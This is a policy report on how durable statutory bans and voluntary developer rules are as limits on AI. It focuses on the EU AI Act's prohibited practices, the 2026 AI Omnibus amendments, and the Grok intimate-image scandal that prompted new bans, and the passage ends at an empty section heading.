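# Legal Bans and Voluntary Company Rules as Lasting Limits on AI Behavior

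## What a floor is and how its durability can be judged

Limits on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do come mainly from laws and company rules. A law can forbid some use of AI and punish those who break it. A company that builds AI can adopt a rule, such as a promise to pause training until certain safeguards are ready, or a refusal to let armed forces use its models. Many company rules are designed to be adjustable. For example, an operator, meaning a business that builds a product on someone else's model, can often switch a default setting on or off. A floor, by contrast, is a minimum limit on AI behavior that no customer, operator or government should be able to lower.

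A floor in law is a statutory prohibition, a ban that a legislature enacts and backs with penalties. A floor in a company's own policy is a voluntary developer rule, which the company sets for itself and can change on its own. Policy writers often call both "red lines". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites a definition of them as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on certain AI behaviors or AI uses". The think tank notes that most red lines come from self-regulation or from soft law (declarations and guidance without legal force), and it considers the European Union's AI Act of 2024 the first law anywhere to set them.

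Calling a rule "non-negotiable" expresses an intention, but legislators amend laws, companies rewrite policies, and regulators sometimes leave rules unenforced. Durability is how far a rule's text, scope, start date and enforcement survive pressure to weaken it.

### Bans and precautions

The AI Act contains both outright bans and duties to take care. Article 5 bans certain uses or types of AI system, called prohibited practices. The European Commission lists nine, including social scoring and indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. The Act classes software that sorts job applications or scores exams as high-risk and allows it only if it meets set requirements. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must assess risks, keep logs, write documentation and design for human oversight. The deployer, which uses the system professionally,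 must monitor it in operation.

A ban differs from a precaution in what a regulator has to prove. A firm that scrapes faces for a database breaks the law however carefully it guards the files, whereas a firm that sells exam-scoring software acts lawfully, and any dispute is about whether it took enough care. Article 9 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition, requires measures that bring the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", and covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. What this standard requires in practice can change greatly while its wording stays the same.

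The line between a ban and a duty is not always clear. In 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material. If the material is only a foreseeable and reproducible result, the provider breaks the ban only when the system also lacks reasonable safeguards. For the maker of a general image generator, the ban therefore works much like a duty to install good filters. Most systems that escape a ban through one of its exceptions still fall into the high-risk class, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, drawing on the Commission's guidelines.

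Company rules split the same way. A refusal to allow surveillance of a country's own citizens is a ban. A safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions, is mostly the other kind of rule. For example, one trigger in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The planned response includes filters on the model's use, access controls and security measures.

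### Who can change a rule

Changing an EU regulation takes three institutions. The Commission, the EU's executive, has to propose the change, and it decides whether to act on anyone else's request for a proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, then have to agree on one text. The European Parliament stresses that neither can legislate without the other. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes up to three readings. Parliament goes first, and if the Council approves its version, that version becomes law. If the Council wants changes, the text goes back for a second reading, where each side has three months (four with an extension) and Parliament can reject the proposal outright. A conciliation committee takes up any remaining disagreement.

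This procedure can be quick. More than 85% of laws under it pass at first reading or early in the second. One example is the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which simplified and amended the AI Act. By the European Commission's dates, the proposal came on 19 November 2025, political agreement on 7 May 2026 and entry into force on 27 July. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text at first reading on 16 June. Three institutions therefore amended a major statute in a little over eight months. The number of required consents measures how many parties can block a change, but it is a poor guide to how long the change takes when none of them wants to block it.

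EU law also has a shorter route, the delegated act, by which the Commission can change a law without a full new legislative procedure where the original law gives it that power. The AI Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list, but it can remove one only if the system no longer poses significant risks and the overall level of protection would not fall. Under *Article 97*, as published online by the European Commission, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. Either can also revoke the power altogether. A delegated act takes effect if neither objects, whereas a proposal in the ordinary procedure needs both to agree. The Commission cannot use this route to change Article 5.

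In the United States, a federal statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. If the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of both chambers can override the veto, the National Constitution Center explains. Repealing a statute takes the same steps as passing one, so a deadlocked Congress leaves old law standing. State laws face the added risk of preemption, which means that federal law can override them.

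An executive order is a written directive that needs only the president's signature. Under the customary process, which President Kennedy laid down in 1962, the White House budget office reviews the draft and then the Attorney General checks its form and legality. But Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, finds no legal consequence for skipping these steps, and presidents have skipped them for significant orders. A later president can generally revoke or modify any earlier order, but must act to do so. Wilhelm, also writing for Congress's research service, quotes an adviser to George W. Bush who described an order in 2008 as one that future presidents must "repeal or live with".

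Changing a company policy takes only a decision by management or the board. Anthropic lists nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. A company can make some decisions harder for itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve when Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to existing risk. This is a real extra step, but both bodies are part of the company's own governance.

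### Why a revocable promise is weak

Economists and political scientists call this the problem of credible commitment. A promise is credible when others have good reason to expect its maker to keep it even after it becomes a burden. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied the problem in seventeenth-century England, where the promises concerned royal debt. They start from the premise that rules a ruler can easily revise work differently from the same rules when the ruler cannot revise them. Lenders therefore consider who can change the rules as well as how they are worded.

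Reputation gives a ruler some reason to pay, since a king who defaults today will struggle to borrow tomorrow. A simple version of the standard model shows where this reason gives out. Suppose that breaking a promise brings a one-time gain *g*, while keeping it brings a benefit *v* in every later period, and that the promise-maker values each period at a fraction *δ* of the one before. Keeping the promise pays only if

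*g* ≤ *δv* / (1 − *δ*).

If *v* is 10 and *δ* is 0.9, the future is worth 90, and a temptation of 50 is not enough to make the promise-maker break the promise. If *δ* falls to 0.5, the future is worth only 10, and the same temptation is enough. The only change is that the promise-maker has become less patient. Early modern kings usually became impatient because of war, which threatened the regime's survival and made distant benefits look small.

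In 1604–05 the English Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed the assent of Parliament, which represented the people with wealth to lend, to change its agreements. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold within nine years. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to believe the government's promises. They claim only that institutions hold where reputation fails, not that institutions replace reputation.

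Parliament had become what Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls a veto player: a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as a system gains veto players and as their preferences move further apart. But Tsebelis shows that a veto player whose preferences fall between those of the others adds no obstacle. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority rarely stops anything. François Mitterrand, facing a hostile majority, refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, similarly qualifies the English story by showing that extra veto points can make a government's promises more credible, but whether they do depends on the partisan interests in the society. An AI company's board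 therefore adds very little protection if it wants what management wants.

Vetoes also block improvements. Tsebelis remarks that whether stability is welcome depends entirely on whether one likes the status quo. The European common market advanced slowly while governments had to agree unanimously. Once rules from 1987 let qualified majorities decide, governments completed it within five years. The AI Omnibus talks showed the same friction on a small scale. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Finland warned that adding new prohibited practices could complicate and delay the law. The new ban passed anyway, but the warning shows how a procedure that protects existing bans also makes new ones harder to pass.

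When legislators cannot act, Tsebelis expects judges or officials to step in and, in effect, legislate themselves. In his later book, according to a review published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, he predicts that the EU will have more stable policy and that its appointed officials and courts will have more effective power. A rule that is very hard to amend may therefore still change a good deal as people interpret it.

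### Four tests

Amendment procedures protect a rule's wording but do much less to protect its effect, because an authority can leave the rule unenforced without anyone's consent. This report therefore judges each rule's durability by four questions, not by its text alone.

We can judge a floor's durability by four tests. The first is whether its text survived, which we check by comparing versions. The second is whether its scope survived, since exceptions, definitions and official guidance can each narrow a rule even if its central sentence stays the same. The third is whether it took effect by the date in the original law or promise. The fourth is whether it was enforced against the strongest party it covers.

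That last question is the hardest to answer, and it sets the hardest test for a rule to pass. The strongest party is whoever has the most money, power or legal skill to resist, which may be the largest developer or a government agency. For a voluntary developer rule, it is often the company itself or its most valuable customer, so enforcement means delaying a profitable model or turning down a large contract. A lack of enforcement cases proves little on its own, because everyone may be obeying. An open violation by a powerful party counts against a rule if nothing follows. A rule too new to have faced a serious violation has not yet been tested in this way.

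A ban can pass the test of text but fail the test of enforcement. In an invented example, a country bans software that rates job applicants by their facial expressions. The ban took effect on schedule, and four years later its wording is unchanged and no exceptions have been added. The labor inspectorate has fined two small recruitment agencies and a startup with twelve employees. But the country's largest employer uses the software on every applicant and mentions it in its job advertisements. The inspectorate has left complaints about that employer unopened for three years because it has four lawyers and the employer has sixty. Applicants to that employer are no better off than if parliament had repealed the ban.

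### Three rival claims

People who study or write these rules disagree about which kind holds up, and three positions recur.

One position is that only law lasts. It relies on the argument about kings and lenders, that voluntary good behavior gives way under strain and a limit holds only if its maker cannot lift it alone. Law can also impose penalties. Under the AI Act, a prohibited practice can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic, an AI developer, gives this position some support. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide safety recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. It thinks the best way to carry out the recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. If this position is right, statutes should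 do better than company rules on all four tests, most visibly when compliance becomes expensive.

Defenders of company rules reply that such rules adapt faster than law and can set limits where no law applies. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and says that AI is moving too fast to specify in advance exactly which evaluations will show that a model has become dangerous. On this view, frequent revision is a sign that the policy is working properly. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* notes that the AI Act exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer's refusal may set a limit there that the Act does not. If the defenders are right, at least some voluntary rules will hold against a powerful customer where no statute applies.

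The remaining claim is that law merely moves the target of lobbying. People and organizations affected by a rule have a reason to lobby whoever writes it. When a company sets the rule, investors, customers and governments press its management. Once the rule becomes law, the affected companies turn to legislators, and then to the officials who draft guidance and decide which cases to open. The danger is capture, in which those a rule-maker is meant to restrain steer it towards their own interests. If the claim is right, a statute's text should survive rather well, and the damage should appear in its exceptions, its postponed dates and the cases that nobody brings.

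## The EU's banned AI practices during the 2026 simplification of the AI Act

The EU AI Act offers an early test of these claims, because legislators reopened it barely two years after adopting it. The AI Omnibus postponed or softened several of the Act's duties. It kept all eight original bans in Article 5 and added two more, on AI-made intimate images and on child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts these two as one, so its list has nine bans. The bans and the duties were in the same law and went through the same amendment procedure, so the procedure alone cannot explain why legislators kept every ban but postponed or softened several duties.

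### The eight original bans

In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, Smuha (2025) reprints the original Act with a short introduction and notes that many of the bans have detailed conditions and exceptions. The examples below are illustrations, not decided cases.

| Banned practice | Example |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in a way that distorts their behavior and causes significant harm | A scam system that imitates a relative's voice so that a pensioner hands over savings |
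| Exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same result | A chatbot that steers people in heavy debt towards ruinous loans |
| Social scoring that leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | A city that moves a family down the housing list because of what its members post online |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Police software that marks a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and temperament |
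| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | A company that copies every portrait it finds on social networks into a searchable file |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Call-center software that scores employees' moods from their voices |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | A shop camera that guesses customers' religion from their faces |
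| Police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, outside three listed aims | Scanning every face in a railway station to find people with unpaid fines |

Violations of some of these bans are much easier to prove than violations of others. For the ban on manipulation, an authority must establish that the system used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, that these seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to follow. For the ban on scraping faces, an authority does not have to show harm, only that the system builds or expands a facial recognition database through untargeted scraping.

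Most of the bans cover selling a system as well as using it, but the ban on live face recognition covers only use by or for the police, so a manufacturer does not break Article 5 by selling the cameras. Police and security bodies also have exceptions, which a later section describes.

Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most other breaches carry fines of at most €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €700,000.

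Public bodies face much less certain penalties. Each member state decides how far authorities may fine its public bodies, and fines on the EU's own institutions are capped at €1.5 million. The uncertainty matters because the organisations that predict crime or scan crowds are mostly public bodies. Lazaro Cabrera, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2025), expected states to vary a good deal in how they fine public authorities, "if at all".

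### When the bans became enforceable

The bans applied from 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. The Commission published its guidelines on them two days later. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that versions in all the EU's official languages followed only on 29 July 2025.

Sources disagree about when authorities could first punish a violation. The Future of Privacy Forum says the bans became enforceable on 2 August 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) told clients the same month that authorities could now impose fines. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) puts the start of enforcement a year later, on 2 August 2026.

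The disagreement comes from Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates. The Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, and a chapter starts earlier only if Article 113 lists it. Article 113 lists Chapter XII, on penalties, for 2 August 2025, and the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps that date. It does not list Chapter IX, which covers market surveillance, such as checking products on sale, demanding documents from their makers and ordering the makers to fix or withdraw products that break the rules. The Act's fines therefore began in August 2025, a year before its powers of investigation.

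The later date better indicates when a company had reason to fear a case. An authority can do little with a maximum fine until it can investigate, unless national law has already given it powers. The fines also needed national legislation, because Article 99 leaves each member state to write its own rules on penalties.

The EU's strictest AI rules applied for eighteen months before the Act's enforcement system was complete. This gap was in the statute from the day it passed and did not come from any later weakening of the rules. The original bans did well on start dates, because they began on the date set in the Act and the Omnibus did not change the date of their enforcement.

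### The AI Omnibus from proposal to law

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin, so the other EU bodies had to work quickly. The preamble and footnotes of the law's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give the dates of their opinions. The EU's two data protection bodies issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, and the Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, followed on 18 March. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments, gave its opinion on 7 May, the day the negotiators reached their political deal, so that opinion can hardly have shaped the result.

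Parliament voted on the Omnibus on 16 June, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July. The original Act had allowed twenty days between publication and entry into force, but legislators had less time for the Omnibus. It had to take effect before 2 August, when the high-risk duties it postponed would otherwise have begun.

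In the final law, the negotiators set a fixed start date of 2 December 2027 for the duties on stand-alone high-risk uses. The Commission had proposed that these duties start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The fixed date gives companies certainty and denies the Commission the power to decide when a major part of the Act begins, but it also prevents the duties from starting early if the standards are ready sooner.

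| Rule | Original Act | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | In application from 2 February 2025 | Same wording, same date; two bans added from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring and exams | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for Annex I products, such as toys and lifts | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028; machinery moves to its own law |
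| AI literacy | Measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level among staff; from 2 February 2025 | Measures to support its development, with no guaranteed level |
| Public registration of Annex III systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Required | Still required, with two items of information fewer |

The AI literacy duty is the most useful comparison for the bans. It requires companies and public bodies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it, and it began to apply on the same day as the bans. Legislators softened it after it had applied for almost eighteen months, so the bans cannot have survived merely because they already applied.

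Cost is a more likely explanation. The AI literacy duty applies to every provider and deployer of AI systems, and the European Union justifies softening it partly by the burden on smaller companies. The ban on social scoring costs most companies nothing because they don't want to score people, so few had much to gain from its repeal. Legislators may also have found it easier to present a softer training duty as simplification than to publicly defend legalizing the use of AI to read employees' emotions.

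The literacy duty was also hard to enforce even before the change. Article 99 sets no fine for breaching it, so penalties depended on each state's own law. The new wording adds that no one has to guarantee "any specific level" of literacy in any individual. An authority bringing a case would now have to argue that an employer had taken no real measures at all.

The change to registration affects systems that are on the Annex III list but exempt from the high-risk class. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgment itself, but it must document its reasons and enter the system in a public EU database, where journalists and researchers can see who has claimed the exemption. Legislators kept the database entry but removed two of the items it must contain. Regulators lose little, because providers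 must still document their assessments and authorities can still ask to see them, but the public record is less detailed.

Legislators narrowed the rules for AI in physical products as well as delaying them. A product's AI is usually classed as high-risk because it is a safety component. A component now counts as one only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count. The Act's high-risk duties also no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the separate law on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Whether the protection stays the same will depend on what the Commission writes.

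Legislators did treat the bans more strictly in one respect. They extended the lower ceiling on fines for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category, but not for breaches of Article 5. A small mid-cap that uses a banned system therefore still faces the higher maximum.

### Systems sold before the deadline

The sixteen-month delay may permanently exempt some systems from the high-risk duties. Under Article 111(2), these duties apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act included this exemption, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus ties the cut-off to the new starting dates, so any system that companies launch during the delay can qualify too.

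The preamble also specifies that the exemption applies to the type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling other units of the same model. For example, a company could first sell a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and leave the design unchanged. In 2030 it could still sell the program to new employers without the risk assessment, logs and human oversight that the Act requires for a rival product launched in January 2028.

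It is hard to predict how many systems will escape this way. Companies often revise AI software, and a significant redesign makes a system subject to the full set of duties. But the rule also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improvements that an authority might call significant, which is an awkward incentive for a safety law to create.

Public authorities do not get this open-ended exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. This date appears in the Omnibus but is not new. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which prints the old and new wording together, shows the same date in both. The general start date moved later, but this deadline did not, so the extra time for older systems meant for public authorities shrank from four years to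 two years and eight months for Annex III uses.

The bans have no exemption for older systems. Article 111 expressly leaves Article 5 unaffected, so a company that had built its face database years earlier could not use the system's age as a defence once the ban applied.

### Missing standards as the reason for delay

The official reason for the delay is that the tools for compliance were not ready. The high-risk duties are broad. A provider has to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the Act does not set a numerical level. European standardization bodies are supposed to turn such requirements into technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonized standard, meaning one written for this purpose at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the law. Without these standards, each company has to work out for itself what an authority will later accept.

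The European Union says that standards, guidance and the establishment of national authorities all came late, and concludes that compliance had been more burdensome than expected. This is a serious argument when applied to the duties. A company that guesses wrong about what the standards will require may pay for its testing and documentation twice, and a small company may decide to stay out of the market.

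The argument seems weaker given that the European Commission and the member states were themselves late. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but in its review of 20 May the Commission described them as still in preparation. The states had also been slow to set up their authorities. The people the duties are meant to protect, such as job applicants and students, had no part in these delays but must wait longer for protection.

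The new dates may not be final either. They no longer depend on the standards, and the law only tells the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in good time. If the standards are late again in the autumn of 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument for another postponement and cite this one as a precedent.

This reasoning does not easily apply to the bans in Article 5. A company needs no technical standard to stop scraping images of faces. Some of the bans contain vague terms, such as "significant harm", and guidelines help with those. But a company can usually comply with a ban by refraining from the practice, which it can do on the first day. Delays in preparing standards and other compliance tools are therefore a much weaker excuse for postponing prohibitions than for postponing precautions.

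### Two lists with different locks

Only new legislation can change the bans in Article 5, whereas the Commission can add or remove high-risk uses in Annex III by delegated act.

The Commission may add a use to Annex III only within one of the eight areas the annex already covers, such as education or employment, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed. The Act lists factors for the Commission to weigh, including how many people the use affects, whether they can opt out and whether the harm can be undone.

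One member state asked whether self-help chatbots that offer emotional support but do not count as medical devices should be classified as high-risk. The European Commission found that most of them fit none of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. It noted that the most harmful ones might already fall under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, and decided to collect evidence before considering any change.

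The Omnibus widened this difference between the two lists by giving the Commission a new power over the duties for high-risk products, with no comparable power over the bans in Article 5. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where providers of these products may be excused from particular duties because another EU product law gives equal protection. The overall level of protection must not drop, and Parliament or the Council can object. Still, officials will now decide product by product which duties are redundant, in technical documents that few people outside the affected industries are likely to read.

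A future Commission could not remove a ban on its own, but it could rewrite the guidelines for interpreting it, since the Act lets the Commission update them whenever it considers this necessary. The guidelines do not bind courts, but authorities with few cases to learn from will probably rely on them. The Commission also cannot add a ban to Article 5 on its own. If it finds a new practice that deserves one, it can only propose a law.

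### The first annual review

Article 112(1) requires the European Commission to check every year whether the list of bans or the uses in Annex III need amending. The first review appeared on 20 May 2026. The Commission set two conditions for amending the bans in Article 5. A new or emerging practice had to undermine EU values or fundamental rights and fall outside the existing bans, and other EU laws had to leave a gap. The Commission then drew on the views of member states, a public consultation and a database of reported AI incidents.

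The member states gave their views through their representatives on the AI Board. At a meeting in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was lack of experience, since the bans had applied for three months, enforcement had not begun, and there were hardly any concrete cases. One state raised the possibility of banning AI systems meant to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought existing law covered this well enough but promised to monitor the issue.

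The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, 409 of them from organizations. Companies sent 150, associations 93, and civil society organizations 56. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further bans, and most did not ask to remove any ban. The proposals included a broader ban on emotion recognition, especially in migration, and action against addictive design.

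These figures suggest that there was no organized campaign against Article 5, but they are weaker evidence of active support, because the Commission counted respondents who left the question blank as satisfied with the existing list. The consultation dealt mainly with high-risk systems, so many respondents may have skipped the question because it did not concern them.

The Commission took its incidents from an OECD monitor that collects reports chiefly from the media. The monitor contained 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and roughly two-thirds of those, or about 750 incidents, were relevant to the bans, either because a ban seemed to cover them or because the practice was similar to a banned one. They included cases of live biometric identification and of emotion recognition at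 work.

These incidents can't be read as 750 violations, because they came from all over the world, the summaries were often too short for a legal judgment, and thirteen of the seventeen months came before the bans took effect. But the exercise does indicate that the list was aimed at things people actually do. This matters because a ban on a practice nobody wanted would be easy to keep but would protect no one.

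The review found one likely gap, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Negotiators had already agreed to ban such systems thirteen days earlier, after a scandal described in the next section. In this first round, public outrage led legislators to act before the review meant to inform them. The review's evidence was largely a year old, and a footnote still described the Omnibus as under negotiation.

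The Commission could report very little on how the existing bans were working. It wrote that a more substantial evaluation would be possible only after the bans had applied for at least a year. They had already applied for more than fifteen months when the review appeared, but without enforcement there was still almost no experience to evaluate. The next review was due later in 2026.

### Enforcement so far

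There seem to have been no enforcement cases in the first eighteen months of the bans, which limits how informative an annual review can be. About a year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement or other regulatory action under Article 5. It also found that responsibility was spread across many authorities, sometimes with several in the same country handling different bans.

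Article 5 lost none of its wording, but many countries did not yet have the authorities meant to enforce it. The Act's chapter on governance, which requires states to name these authorities, had applied since August 2025. In May 2026, the European Commission reported that states were still designating theirs. Governments had failed to carry out a law they had themselves approved in the Council, which they could do without amending the Act.

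That record should not count too heavily against the bans. The Act's powers of investigation did not apply until 2 August 2026, so by early December authorities had held the full powers for only four months, which is little time to investigate a large company and hear its defense. Some companies may also have quietly dropped a banned product because of the law.

The Omnibus has also changed who would bring the most important cases. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, is now solely responsible for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks). The latter include the chatbots that leading developers run on their own models. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose the fines for breaches of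 Article 5. It can add daily penalties when a company refuses to cooperate.

This probably improves enforcement against the strongest companies. A small national authority might hesitate to take on one of the world's richest companies, while the Commission has more resources and no single national economy to protect. The danger is that enforcement against them now depends on one body. A national authority that suspects one of these companies can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will or explain why it won't. The Office may also close a case by accepting binding promises from the company. This can stop a harmful practice quickly, but it can also let a powerful company avoid a formal finding that it broke the law.

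National authorities still supervise the systems that police and border authorities provide, as well as most systems used by ordinary deployers. Enforcement for these systems may differ sharply from country to country. Bogucki, another expert interviewed by Euronews, expected states to have "very different political appetites" for enforcing the bans on biometric identification. Lazaro Cabrera thought that companies would gain only a limited advantage by choosing a lenient country, because any national authority can act against a product that enters the EU market. This safeguard does little against a police force, because the force uses its system at home and answers to its own state's authorities.

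Claims of fines under Article 5 are fairly easy to check because the AI Office must publish its decisions, including the parties' names and any penalties, and each member state must report its fines to the Commission every year. A claimed fine that no authority has announced is therefore quite doubtful.

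## How failed safeguards at Grok led to an EU ban on AI-made intimate images

The two bans that legislators added to Article 5 in 2026 followed the failure of a voluntary developer rule. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. xAI's acceptable use policy forbade users to depict real people in a pornographic manner or to sexualize children, but Grok's filters did not enforce this rule. In late December 2025, users found that they could reply to a stranger's photo, ask Grok to undress the person or put them in a bikini, and get a picture that everyone on X could see.

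Estimates of the scale depend on what is counted. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports thousands of nude images, some of minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that there were about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, so its figure covers much more than nudity.

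On 9 January 2026 X restricted Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers, who could still use it as before. Five days later the company announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people on X to show them in revealing clothing. By then regulators had begun to act. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) names four that opened formal investigations: the Commission, the Irish Data Protection Commission and, in Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office and the media regulator Ofcom. They could use laws on online platforms and personal data, but the EU had no ban on the AI system itself for the Commission to enforce.

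### Why the existing bans did not apply

None of the eight original bans mentioned AI systems that make intimate images. The bans on manipulation and exploitation came closest, but both cover people whose behavior an AI system distorts. A woman shown in a fake nude picture has not made any decision, and may not know the picture exists.

Other EU laws mostly dealt with an image after someone had made it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticizes these laws for relying on victims to find and report the images, and for placing the strictest duties on the largest platforms when most of the material is on small sites, often offshore. EU law also sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas the American Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours.

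The same researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The count includes eight members whose manipulated images were online and 22 whose portrait or biography appeared on pages next to a link to a nudifier, an app that removes the clothes from people in photos.

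A ban on the tools was meant to work earlier. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, described it as "stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

### How the ban entered a simplification law

The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, but Parliament and the Council were already working on amendments to it when the scandal broke. Koever (*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026) traces the ban to an initiative by MEPs. The Council added its own version to its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 (Tech Jacks Solutions, *European Council Adds AI Nudification Ban to AI Act Proposal*, 2026), and Parliament had a similar text. In June, Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

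The Omnibus was a fast way to pass the new bans because its postponements had to take effect before 2 August. A separate proposal would have started months later and had no such deadline. But Parliament voted on the package as one text, so MEPs who wanted the bans also had to accept the delayed and softened duties.

### What the two bans cover

Article 5(1)(ba) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Article 5(1)(bb) bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. On their own, these provisions would outlaw many capable image generators, since a determined user could produce such images with them. Article 5(1a) therefore limits when a provider or deployer is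 in breach.

A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a typical nudifier. A company may still sell a tool for making intimate images of consenting adults, but only if it distributes the tool in a way that lets it reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured.

A provider with no such purpose can also break the ban, but an authority then has more to show:

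- The material is a reasonably foreseeable outcome of how the provider designed or trained the system, or of what users can do with it.
- Users can reproduce that outcome without significant technical modification, so a single freak result is not enough.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

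The rule for deployers is narrower, since they break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the material. An advertising agency that uses a badly filtered generator for pictures of shoes doesn't break it, even if the software produces a nude by accident. The Act counts only professional users as deployers, although Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. If a teenager at home makes a nude image from a classmate's photo, the victim has to rely on criminal law or a civil claim.

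Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the picture in question. A model who once posed nude has not agreed to a new AI-made image. The ban does not cover retouching an existing intimate photo, such as adjusting its brightness, as long as the result exposes nothing more. Doctors may exceptionally use such systems on patients who cannot consent, for example in an emergency. The ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent, but it exempts conduct that national law justifies, such as police investigations and tests of whether a system complies.

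The picture must also look real, meaning that the person's face, voice or body is credible. The ban therefore covers a lifelike nude on the surface of the moon but not a cartoon. The preamble lists the intimate parts and excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of them and show no sexual activity. Article 5 will therefore normally not apply if a user has a chatbot put a colleague in a bikini, although such requests made up a large part of the Grok scandal.

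### A general image model with a weak filter

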